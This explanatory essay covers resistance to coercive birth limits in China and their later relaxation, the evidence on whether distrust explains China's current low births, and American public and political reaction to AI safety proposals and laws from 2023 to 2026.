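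Fertility dropped to 2.25 births per woman in 1983, the largest fall in a single year since 1978, according to *Bureaucratic capacity and state society relations* (2012). But Beijing received a large number of complaints. Officials later cited as a sign of progress a 75 per cent fall in letters from the public about birth planning between 1983 and 1985.

In the spring of 1984 the Central Committee issued Document 7, a report by the party leaders of the State Family Planning Commission. The leaders admitted that they had demanded too much of the localities in 1983 and had considered coercion unavoidable because the task was so heavy. "The main responsibility is ours", they wrote. They told cadres to stop destroying people's means of making a living as a punishment, and wanted birth limits that would be "acceptable to the peasants".

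Document 7 made a small immediate concession, raising the share of couples who could have a second child from under 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. It also provided for more exceptions wherever third births declined, a policy officials called "opening a small hole to close a large hole". The share of rural couples allowed a second child rose to 20 per cent in 1985 and to about 50 per cent in 1986, when those with a single daughter became eligible. In May 1988 the commission made that exception national policy. By mid-1989, eighteen provinces and regions allowed a second child after a girl, and six others, including Guangdong and Yunnan, generally allowed two children.

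Resistance was an important cause of the retreat, since the commission's leaders named the villagers' reaction as a reason for it. It mattered because the party was breaking up the communes and needed farmers to invest in their land. A second directive that year gave farmers 15-year leases, which made it harder for cadres to use land as a reward or punishment. If the communes had still controlled farmers' food and work, the leaders might have felt able to ignore the anger. Beijing also wanted to cut the fees that villages charged, and the sterilization drive had been expensive. Wuhan spent a million yuan on it, although its birth planning budget for all of 1983 was 600,000.

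The exception for daughters also served the leaders' own purposes. When the Politburo's Standing Committee, the party's highest body, reaffirmed it in March 1988, its members argued that it made rural enforcement easier, prevented the killing of baby girls, improved China's image abroad and reduced third births.

Coercion continued after Document 7. In 1985, an anthropologist watched a campaign in a village near Xiamen, in Fujian, in which officials assigned quotas of operations to particular people. But he considered it less brutal than the earlier campaigns villagers had described to him.

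### The tightening around 1990

Fertility rose between 1985 and 1987, and opponents of relaxing the birth limits blamed the officials who had approved the change. Newspaper articles warned of a "human wave", and at least one writer openly called for coercion. By the end of 1989 the population had passed the target for 1990.

The leaders kept the exceptions but enforced the remaining limits much more strictly. In 1991 the Central Committee and the cabinet ordered stricter enforcement everywhere. Birth planning became a "one-vote veto" on officials' careers, which meant that an official who failed in this area got no credit for good results in others. The rule applied to the top party and government leaders at each level up to the province, including provincial governors.

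Abortions reached 14 million in 1991, nearly as many as in 1983, and fell to 7.5 million by 1995. Sterilizations averaged about 6 million a year in 1990–94 and just under 3 million in 1995–98. According to the programme's own statistics, third and later children fell from 19 to 5 per cent of all births over the 1990s. Greenhalgh and Winckler think the trend is real but the figures exaggerated. The veto gave officials a stronger reason both to prevent births and to hide them.

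In 1995 the programme's leaders said short, intensive campaigns were not allowed and set a timetable for ending them by 2000. Nearly half the provinces revised their rules in the late 1990s, and all of these reportedly dropped compulsory sterilization after a second child. No outsider could check how far villages complied.

It is hard to tell whether coercion discredited contraception in China. By the late 1990s more than 90 per cent of married women aged 15 to 49 reportedly used it, but the state required them to, so the figure is weak evidence of their attitudes. Vasectomy declined, as it had in India, from at least a million operations in nearly every year of the 1970s and 1980s to 330,000 in 1998. Women's share of sterilizations rose from 59 per cent in the early 1970s to 84 per cent in the late 1990s. China had no lost election and no single year remembered for forced vasectomies, so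 it is less likely that the Emergency alone explains why Indian men avoided the operation.

### Linyi, Bobai and Feng Jianmei

Villagers' complaints reached a wider public around the turn of the century. In 2000, officials in Caidian, Hubei, had medical workers inject a pregnant woman with saline to kill her fourth child just before birth. The baby survived, and the officials took it from the parents and drowned it in a paddy field. Villagers were afraid to speak, but the story spread on the internet, national newspapers and broadcasters reported it, and the provincial government promised to punish those responsible. Greenhalgh and Winckler saw this as a reason to hope for real change. Three later cases show that the change was limited.

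In 2005 officials in Linyi, a largely rural city region of about ten million people in Shandong province, forced women to have abortions and sterilizations and detained the relatives of those who fled. Chen Guangcheng, a blind, self-taught lawyer from a local village, recorded people's accounts and tried to sue on their behalf. He could cite a 2001 national law that forbade officials to violate citizens' rights while enforcing birth limits. Chen's side estimated that the campaign had affected 130,000 people, a figure nobody could independently check.

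In September 2005 the national family planning commission acknowledged that some Linyi officials had broken the law, and said several had lost their posts or were under investigation. But the local authorities confined Chen to his home, and in 2006 a court sentenced him to four years and three months in prison for damaging property and disrupting traffic. After his release in 2010 the local authorities confined him to his home again. He escaped in April 2012, reached the US embassy in Beijing and left for the United States the next month.

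The German scholar Thomas Scharping argued in 2003 that forced abortion and sterilization had been relatively rare since the mid-1980s. The campaigns of the early 1990s and the events in Linyi suggest that he was too optimistic. Local leaders could still use force when their birth figures were too high.

In 2007, officials in Bobai, a county in the southern region of Guangxi, came under pressure from their superiors for missing birth targets. They demanded fines for extra children, some born many years earlier. When families could not pay, officials took their furniture and livestock and damaged their homes. In May, thousands of people in several towns attacked government offices and burned vehicles. Police detained 28 people, according to state media, and reports of deaths remained unconfirmed. The county sent officials to villages to listen to complaints, but the government did not abolish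 the fines.

Feng Jianmei, a 22-year-old woman in Ankang, Shaanxi province, was seven months pregnant with her second child in June 2012 when officials demanded 40,000 yuan that her family did not have. They took her to a hospital, where staff induced an abortion. A relative posted a photograph online of her lying beside the dead fetus, causing an outcry across China. The city government apologized, the authorities dismissed two officials and disciplined others, and the family accepted about 70,000 yuan in compensation. After the family spoke to foreign journalists, people hung banners near their home calling them traitors. Within weeks, a group of Chinese scholars published an open letter asking the government to change the family planning law.

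In Linyi and Ankang, higher authorities blamed local officials for breaking the rules and left the rules in place, much as Indian politicians in 1977 blamed "excesses". The local officials had broken the law, but they did so to meet targets that their superiors had set and judged them by.

### Why the limits outlasted India's campaign

The Indian and Chinese governments both backed away from mass sterilization within about a year. After the 1977 election, no Indian national government dared to revive compulsion, but China's leaders strengthened it again around 1990.

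Elections explain much of this. The Janata Party kept almost the same birth-rate goals as Congress, but it had won votes by attacking forced sterilization and, once elected, had the power to end it. In China, nobody could win national power by appealing to villagers' anger. Some villages held elections in the 1990s, and birth planning came up in them, but village leaders had no power over national limits.

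Mrs Gandhi had to face an election campaign in which newspapers could report the raids, but China's leaders never did. They still learned something about the resistance, because they read letters of complaint, commissioned surveys and let experts argue for a two-child rule from 1984. Newspapers also reported infanticide and attacks on cadres. But the party prevented any public challenge to birth limits as such, and any organization that could link grievances across counties. Chen tried to link them in Linyi, and a court in Shandong punished him more severely than the authorities are known to have punished most of the officials he accused.

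In India the pressure on officials' careers depended largely on Sanjay Gandhi and ended when he lost his influence. China built a permanent system, with birth planning commissions at every level of government and, by the late 1990s, an association with 83 million volunteers. Many offices relied on fines for part of their funding. Thousands of officials therefore stood to lose their careers or income if the limits ended, even when the original reasons for the limits had weakened.

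White also attributes the policy's long duration to unity among the leaders. She argues that until the late 1990s, conservatives and reformers agreed that population growth was the greatest threat to China's development. Scharping documents many years of controversy among the leaders. Both can be right, because the arguments White described in 1991 were about how many couples should be allowed a second child, and even the most liberal advisers then wanted a two-child limit.

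Many citizens also accepted that the state could limit births. In a 1992 survey of urban women, 85 per cent said individuals must submit voluntarily to national policy, and 83 per cent said the leaders had no choice but to control the population. Such answers are unreliable in a country where disagreeing could be risky. But 42 per cent said in the same survey that the number of children should be up to the individual, so fear cannot explain every answer. In rural Shaanxi, Greenhalgh and Winckler found that villagers accepted the state's right to make rules and became angry mainly when the rules left them without a son.

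The way people resisted may have helped the policy survive. A couple who hid a child, bribed a nurse or paid the fine got what they wanted, but the limits still applied to their neighbours. The exception for couples whose first child was a girl satisfied many of the families who had most reason to fight. India's campaign gave men much less room for evasion, because officials often demanded an operation at once. If evasion had been harder in China, more villagers might have rioted, as people in Bobai did.

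### The end of the one-child limit

In November 2013 the Communist Party announced that couples could have two children if either partner was an only child. In October 2015 it announced that all couples could have two children from January 2016.

Resistance played a much smaller part in this change than in the one in 1984. The working-age population had begun to shrink in 2012, fertility was well below two births per woman, and a 2011 projection cited by Whyte put the peak of the total population about a decade away. Fewer young workers would have to support more old people, and men would greatly outnumber women in the generations born under the limit. None of these problems was pressing in 1984, when the leaders were still trying to keep the population near 1.2 billion.

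Couples' response to the 2013 rule also suggests that little pressure was left by then. About 11 million couples became eligible for a second child, but only about 1.5 million had applied by the middle of 2015. Housing and schooling had become so expensive that many eligible couples did not want another child. Resistance had been strongest in the early 1980s and around 1990, when the government was tightening its limits or had just done so.

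Protest may still have affected how the limit ended. Feng's case gave scholars who opposed the policy a chance to criticize it publicly, and it made the remaining coercion embarrassing to a government that had less and less use for it. The leaders had presented the one-child rule in 1980 as a measure for one generation, and Greenhalgh and Winckler predicted in 2001 that strict limits would last at least another decade and a half. A government under pressure from voters would probably have dropped them sooner, because the case for them had been weakening for years. In 2013 the government merged the family planning commission with the health ministry, so the limits no longer had a separate ministry to defend them.

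## China's attempts to raise births since 2015

For 35 years, Chinese officials punished couples for having too many children. Since 2016 the government has encouraged births, raising the limit on children twice and starting to pay parents, but annual births fell from 17.9 million in 2016 to 7.9 million in 2025.

One possible reason births remain low is that coercion discredited anything the state now says about having children. There is good evidence that enforcement made some parents distrust officials, but most of those parents are now too old to have more children. For younger couples, there is more evidence that births are low because of costs, late marriage and a habit of small families.

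### From two children to subsidies

Under the two-child rule of January 2016, couples who had a third child still faced heavy fines, and state employees among them could lose their jobs. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, described a mother named Chai who kept her third baby off social media. Her husband would not take the child for a walk near their home in case he met a colleague.

In May 2021 the government raised the limit to three children, and in August a draft law removed the fines. What's on Weibo, a site that follows Chinese social media, reported that the news spread under the slogan "You can have four kids now!"

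In a 2021 decision, the party and cabinet named three obstacles to having children: the cost of raising a child, the burden of childcare and schooling, and the difficulty women have in combining a job with a family. The essay *The Biopolitics of the Three-Child Policy* points out that young Chinese people name the same three. The government did not list distrust of itself as an obstacle, but it had little reason to do so.

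In July 2025 China introduced a national subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about 500 dollars) a year for each child under three, or at most 10,800 yuan per child. By July 2026 that year's payments had reached 25.16 million people, according to the business newspaper Yicai. Chinese women had 26.5 million babies from 2023 to 2025, so if Yicai's figure counts children, most eligible families have received the subsidy, though that does not mean they will have another child.

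The number of childcare places for under-threes rose by 16 per cent in 2025, to 6.66 million. AFP's *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (January 2026) reported that the government was also taxing condoms. The tax is unlikely to raise births much, because condoms cost very little compared with raising a child.

The table gives official birth figures. Those for 2021 to 2025 come from Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026).

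| Year | Births (millions) | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.86 | Two children for all couples |
| 2021 | 10.62 | Three children; fines removed |
| 2022 | 9.56 | |
| 2023 | 9.02 | |
| 2024 | 9.54 | |
| 2025 | 7.92 | National childcare subsidy |

The rise in 2024 was probably temporary, because most of that year fell in the Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese people consider lucky for births. Some of the fall in 2025 was therefore due to timing. But average annual births over the two years, at 8.73 million, were still below the 2023 figure.

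These numbers do not measure the subsidy's effect, because babies born in 2025 were conceived before the government introduced it in July. The first test will be the births of 2026.

In a field experiment in Hubei province, Shi Zhilei, Wang Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that birth subsidies made people more willing to have children, but only above a certain amount. The subsidies reduced the number of people who definitely wanted no child more than they increased the number who wanted one. Half-hearted work by local health officials weakened the effect. If distrust were the main obstacle, larger payments should have made little difference, though the experiment measured stated intentions, which are a weak guide to births.

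### Trust among the parents of the one-child years

The best study of trust, *Responsibility-Shifting through Delegation* (Liu and Han, 2023), uses a 2016 national survey in which people rated their trust in local government officials and in neighbours from 0 to 10. It covers only city parents, because fines in the countryside were too irregular to measure.

Their method relies on the preference for sons. A couple whose first child was a girl had more reason to want a second, so the limit affected them more than it affected a couple with a boy. In the 2000 census, 49 per cent of parents with a firstborn daughter had more than one child, compared with 36 per cent of those with a firstborn son. Few parents chose the sex of a first child, so the difference between the two groups was close to chance. In simplified form the model is

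trust = β × (enforcement × firstborn girl) + enforcement + firstborn girl + province + birth year + controls + error,

where β is the extra change in trust among parents of girls when enforcement is stricter. Liu and Han ran it separately for two periods. Until 1990, government officials enforced the limit themselves. From 1991 the authorities also paid people to report their neighbours and recruited local residents to do much of the work.

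The table shows β in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, for an increase of one standard deviation in enforcement.

| First child born | Who enforced the limit | Trust in local officials | Trust in neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | Officials | −0.42 | No clear change |
| 1991–2010 | Officials and neighbours | No clear change | −0.29 |

More than thirty years after their child was born, parents in the first group still trusted officials less. This is strong evidence that coercion can damage trust for a long time, and it answers the objection that people in China are afraid to admit such distrust in a survey. People in the second group seem to have blamed the neighbours who informed on them, although local governments set the fines and paid the informers.

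The figure of 0.42 is probably less reliable than the figure for neighbours. Data on fines were mostly missing for the 1980s, so Liu and Han measured enforcement by the share of couples using contraception, which also reflects how willing couples were to use it. Resentment is only one possible cause. A couple with one daughter and no son may depend more on the state in old age, and may trust officials less because the pension is poor.

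The result has limited bearing on births today. Parents who had a first child between 1979 and 1985 are now in their sixties or older. The second group is closer in age to the people the government hopes will have more children, and its trust in local officials did not fall. Liu and Han did not study whether distrust affected how many children people had.

### Trust and the number of children people want

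Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The mediating role of trust in government in intergenerational transmission*, found that people with less trust in the government wanted more children, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust lowered births. They used a 2019 survey of 2,340 people aged 18 to 35, who rated their trust in the township government from 1 to 4 and gave their ideal number of children for a family.

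The average ideal was 1.94 children. It was 0.03 lower for each extra point of trust in the government, so the most trusting people gave an ideal about 0.09 lower than the least trusting. The difference is tiny, and the survey asked about families in general, not about people's own plans. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who trust the government expect it to support them in old age and so feel less need for children.

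The data also suggest another explanation. Each additional sibling was associated with an ideal number of children about 0.14 higher, and people with more siblings trusted the township government less. Many of them must have grown up in families that broke the birth limits or resented them. The limits may have caused their distrust, but these people also tend to want more children, so their distrust does not explain why births are low.

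Wang Peijie, Peng Yuxin and Zhang Youlang (2022) found a similar result. They scored the strictness of 216 provincial birth planning documents from 1980 to 2013 and compared the scores with three national surveys from 2010 to 2013. Where the rules had been stricter, people were more likely to support state intervention in births, and they wanted fewer children and fewer sons. Wang and colleagues conclude that people first complied with the policy, then came to agree with it, and then adopted its aims. People may have given the answers they thought safe, and all three surveys took place before the government began asking for more births. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of faith in the state's right to speak about family size.

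Other studies differ on whether trust raises or lowers the wish for children. According to *The Invisible threshold of childbearing*, several find that trust raises it, because couples who trust public services are more confident of getting childcare and medical help.

### A habit of small families

The one-child policy could also have lowered later births without anyone distrusting the government, simply because people who grow up in small families tend to have small families. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Intergenerational Impact of Birth-Control Policies on Fertility*, describe this with a model in which a woman chooses her consumption c and number of children n to maximize

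ln(c) + γ ln(n) − σ |ln(n) − ln(m)|,

where m is the number of children her mother had, γ is how much she values children, and σ is how uncomfortable she feels about differing from her mother. She must pay for both c and n out of her income.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a woman's income would cover ten children if she spent it on nothing else. With no pressure to be like her mother (σ = 0), she has two. If σ is 0.05, she has 2.3 on average if her mother had three, but 1.7 if the state limited her mother to one. The limit therefore lowers births in the next generation, even if the daughter is free to choose and has nothing against the government.

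Guo and colleagues tested whether the one-child rule also lowered births in the next generation, using the 2020 census and the different dates on which provinces introduced the rule. The younger a girl was when the rule began, the less time her mother had had to have more children. Women born a year after the rule began had up to 0.22 fewer children than women born five years before it, after allowing for differences between provinces and birth years. The rule had reduced the number of children their mothers had by 0.33, so about two thirds of the reduction passed to the daughters.

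The women in the study were about 35 or older when the one-child limit ended, so they had spent most of their childbearing years under it. Younger women may behave differently.

Guo and colleagues checked whether the daughters had more schooling, had different jobs or were more likely to live with their parents, and found no significant differences. These checks do not rule out distrust. A woman whose mother went through a forced abortion might have fewer children because she is used to small families, because she fears the state, or both. But the mothers had not wanted fewer children, while their daughters and granddaughters did, which fits familiarity with small families better than distrust of the state.

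### Anger online

Public reactions give the clearest signs of distrust. *The Biopolitics of the Three-Child Policy* cites an analysis of comments on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, that found excitement and hope when the government allowed two children. The three-child policy of 2021 met much more hostility. China Digital Times covered the reaction under the headline *Public Meets “Three-Child Policy” With Skepticism, Ridicule, and Sorrow*.

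The essay connects some of this hostility to memories of the one-child years. People worried that a government that had once forced women to stop having children might now force them to have more. They noticed that under the new rule couples "may" have three children, whereas the one-child rule had "advocated" one, a word that can also mean "demanded". Their fears had some basis, since some local authorities refused men's requests for vasectomies. The feminist writer Lü Pin urged women to resist by refusing to marry or have children.

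*Counting Births, Carrying Memories* (2026), an article from the Asian Studies Association of Australia, draws on interviews with 44 working women, mostly in the technology industry. It argues that they remain cautious because they are unsure whether work, childcare and public life have changed enough for them to trust the state's "invitation". This distrust is partly about employers, and a government could reduce it by protecting mothers' jobs. The sample is too small and too concentrated in one industry to show how common the distrust is.

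Peng Peiyun, who ran the national family planning commission from 1988 to 1998, died on 21 December 2025 at 95. State media called her "an outstanding leader" in work on women and children, but many people on Weibo condemned the policy she had enforced. "Those children who were lost, naked, are waiting for you over there," one person wrote, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). Others blamed the policy for China's shrinking population, according to Republic World's *Death of China's One-Child Policy Chief Met with Online Fury, Not Praise* (2025).

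People who grieve for aborted children may well distrust any government appeal about births, but those who blame Peng for population decline agree with the government's present aim and are angry only that it changed course so late.

The sociologist Wang Feng, quoted in UC Irvine's *Peng Peiyun, 95, dies; official renounced China’s one-child policy* (2025), said Peng later became as determined to abolish the policy as she had been to carry it out. Yi Fuxian, a scientist in Wisconsin who campaigned against the policy for years, objects in *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026) that Peng died without ever having to answer for her actions.

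Online comments are a poor measure of opinion, because angry people are more likely to post and censors remove some of what they write. The comments show that the memory was still strong ten years after the limit ended, but not that it changed anyone's decision about having a child.

### Fines and bereaved parents

The government has not compensated people for how it enforced the limits. Couples fined for a child that later rules would have allowed did not get their money back. For city parents in Liu and Han's study whose first child was born between 1991 and 2010, the fine for an unauthorized birth averaged 3.39 times yearly household income. Families who paid such a fine can reasonably resent a 10,800 yuan subsidy for the same choice today. Hu (2025), in *China Is Now Giving Money to Encourage Couples to Have More Children*, complains that the government still refuses to admit that the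 enforcement was a crime.

Parents who obeyed the one-child limit and then lost their only child have a different grievance. They are known in China as *shidu* ("lost only child") families, and estimates from the early 2010s put their number at about a million. Many were too old to have another child. In the 1980s, officials used slogans promising couples that the government would look after them in old age, and in the 2010s groups of bereaved parents petitioned the family planning authorities in Beijing to keep that promise. The government pays them a monthly allowance but treats it as welfare, not compensation.

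The treatment of these parents could do more to discredit the new policy than the fines, because the parents did what the state asked and suffered for it. A young couple might conclude that they can't rely on official promises about childcare or pensions. No study seems to have tested whether couples who know about such cases have fewer children.

Ma Liang, a professor at Renmin University, has linked low births to lost trust more directly than any other academic, but he does not mainly blame the one-child policy. According to Sun's *China's population crisis reflects diminished public trust*, Ma said the government had repeatedly broken its promises and lost credibility during the pandemic.

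### Costs, marriage and China's neighbours

No study has isolated the effect of distrust on births, so the best available test is whether other causes alone could explain the decline.

High costs and worries about work probably explain much of the fall in births, since young people name them in surveys and marriages have fallen to a record low. Few people in China have children outside marriage, so later and fewer marriages reduce births. The one-child policy also reduced births because the generation it kept small is now having children, so there would be fewer babies even if each woman had as many as before.

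*Fertility Intention to Have a Third Child in China* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,308 people with two children and found that 9.6 per cent planned a third. The odds of planning a third were 3.7 times as high among parents of two daughters, which suggests that some still wanted a son, as villagers had in the 1980s.

According to Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026), Guangdong and Yunnan, which had milder limits than most provinces, were among the nine regions with the highest birth rates in 2025. Those limits may have left people with less distrust or a habit of having larger families, but the government may also have set them because people there already wanted more children.

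The strongest evidence against distrust as the main cause comes from South Korea and Taiwan. Both ran family planning programmes from the 1960s that relied mainly on persuasion, cheap services and payments, and neither set a legal limit on births. In 2022 South Korea had 0.78 births per woman and Taiwan 0.87, while estimates for China ranged from 1.06 to 1.08. Zheng and colleagues note that South Korea offers a wide range of family benefits but has still not raised its birth rate to replacement level.

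China is poorer and more rural than South Korea or Taiwan, so one would expect its fertility to exceed theirs by more than it does. The one-child policy may explain why the gap is not wider, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the policy lowered fertility mainly by making small families normal.

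## Public reaction to AI safety demands, 2023–2026

Governments in India and China forced birth control on people and dealt with the reaction afterwards. People have argued about the use of force over AI since 2023, but as of November 2026 no government appears to have coerced the general public in the name of AI risk. Existing AI safety laws apply to companies. They require developers to publish safety plans or report accidents, and the usual penalty is a fine. American limits on exporting AI chips are stricter, but they also apply to companies, and the US government has justified them mainly by its rivalry with China.

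People could still have turned against safety measures for other reasons. In 2023 a well-known researcher proposed airstrikes to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development, and in 2026 a man who had written about human extinction allegedly firebombed the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Nearly all the evidence on public reaction comes from the United States, and it contains little sign of lost support so far.

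### The Time article of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, who had warned about AI for two decades, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

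In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (*Time*, 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that making a superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and that a first failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

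At a White House briefing soon afterwards, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Reporters laughed, according to Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, thanked Doocy for the drama and said that the government had a comprehensive process for dealing with AI. But the article did not lead experts to dismiss the warning. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

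Critics shortened the proposal to "bomb the data centers". Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers* preserves a press headline with much the same wording. Mike Solana, founder of the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, attacked the proposal in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. He argued that most people who predicted extinction could not really believe it, because they behaved so moderately, and compared them with opponents of abortion who call it murder but would never attack a clinic. He did not expect Yudkowsky to hurt anyone, but he wrote "You're going to get someone killed" because he thought unstable people might take such talk as a reason for violence.

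Yet Solana agreed that AI carried a great deal of risk and wanted much more transparency from the companies building it. His contempt for the proposed airstrikes had not turned him against this mild safety measure, though he is only one writer.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky complained that he had never written the words "bombing datacenters". He said he had meant force used by governments under a treaty, after diplomacy had failed, which other countries could predict and avoid, not "some guy with a truck bomb". His complaint about the wording is fair, but Solana had also quoted the passage on nuclear risk accurately. Yudkowsky had earlier talked in an interview about a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons. According to comments on the piece, he has since withdrawn that remark and apologized for it.

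Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears worried about the article too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers care about AI safety, one commenter expected the proposal to fail and to damage the field's credibility with people who wanted to make AI safe and still use it. Another had shown the article to four friends outside the field. One thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically, and a second favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought.

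The commenters disagreed mainly about how likely extinction was. One said a greater risk of nuclear war would be worth accepting if extinction were 99 per cent certain, but put the probability below 20 per cent and called the plan insane. Others replied that governments already stop some weapons programmes by force, and pointed to Israel's airstrikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these cases are a poor guide to what would follow a strike on China.

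MIRI still wants a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later proposal from its staff (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), would stop dangerous advances by treaty while leaving people free to use today's safe applications.

### From SB 1047 to the state laws

The first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a much milder bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose violations led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

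OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Some opponents warned that it would send developers to prison. This exaggerated a clause on false statements, which the legislature later removed. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it judged models by their cost and size, regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

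Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to undergo audits. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly. The legal news site Mondaq reported that New York had finalized the act by April 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Supporters of regulation lost a year and the compulsory audits in the fight over SB 1047, but AI safety laws remained politically possible. Most of the known opposition to SB 1047 had come from companies, investors and politicians, so the veto is weak evidence of what the public thought.

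Many AI companies then sought federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that would override the states' own. Supporters say that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down. The strongest objection is that Congress has not passed general safety rules for AI, so pre-emption could remove the only ones that exist. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

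### Campaign money and the elections of November 2026

In August 2025 supporters of pre-emption launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, backed candidates who wanted more oversight of AI. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Public First had raised 80 million dollars before the vote, half of it from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The campaign for AI safety rules thus relied heavily on one AI company, which is awkward because most voters distrust such companies.

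The networks' biggest clash was over Bores, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent 8 million dollars against him, and he lost in June. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs". But Public First had spent 15 million dollars on his behalf, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

The same report gives each network's results in November.

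| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light national rules that override the states | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future has the better record because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly taken a position on AI. Most of the candidates it backed in riskier races lost. The worst defeat was in strongly Republican South Carolina, where two committees spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham. Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped to write Colorado's AI law, but several Republicans it backed also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Because Republicans lost on both sides of the AI dispute, the national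 swing to the Democrats probably mattered more than candidates' views on regulation.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, treat the 2026 US elections as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Their best examples are Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Both campaigned on voters' unease about the data centres being built in their states. These wins don't necessarily show support for AI safety demands, since a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

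Exit polls don't settle how much AI mattered to voters either. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, but the question combined two issues and prompted people to think about them. Just before the vote, HR NEWS (2026) noted in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that Americans were wary of AI but did not yet rank it high among the issues deciding their votes.

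The industry seems to have noticed the public's wariness. According to HR NEWS, an analysis by The Intercept found that the two networks spent 50.7 million dollars on the primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept thought the industry had pulled back once it saw how the public felt. Leading the Future says instead that money has more effect in primaries, where voters do not yet know the candidates. Both explanations may be true, but evidently neither network thought that publicly attacking safety rules would win a close race.

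### Blockades, threats and a firebomb

Most protest about AI risk has been peaceful. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, relies on petitions and public education. Members of Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested several of them. These arrests were state coercion against people demanding AI safety, whereas India and China used state coercion to carry out family planning.

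In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat, but nobody attacked the building. Wired reported that the company linked the threat to a former member of Stop AI.

The most serious case came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco at about 3:40 a.m. and set fire to the gate. Security staff put the fire out, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. According to Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*, investigators say he was carrying a plan to kill Altman, along with the names and personal details of other senior people in AI.

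There is strong evidence that the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home feared human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes "A Eulogy for Man", an essay on his blog in which he warned that AI would wipe out humanity and praised a "warrior" willing to kill for his ideas. But the case is unfinished. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and that new details about his mental health came out in court.

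Police also investigated a shooting at Altman's home around the same time and detained two other people. Police had not linked it to the firebombing, and no motive was known, so the shooting should not count as violence over AI risk.

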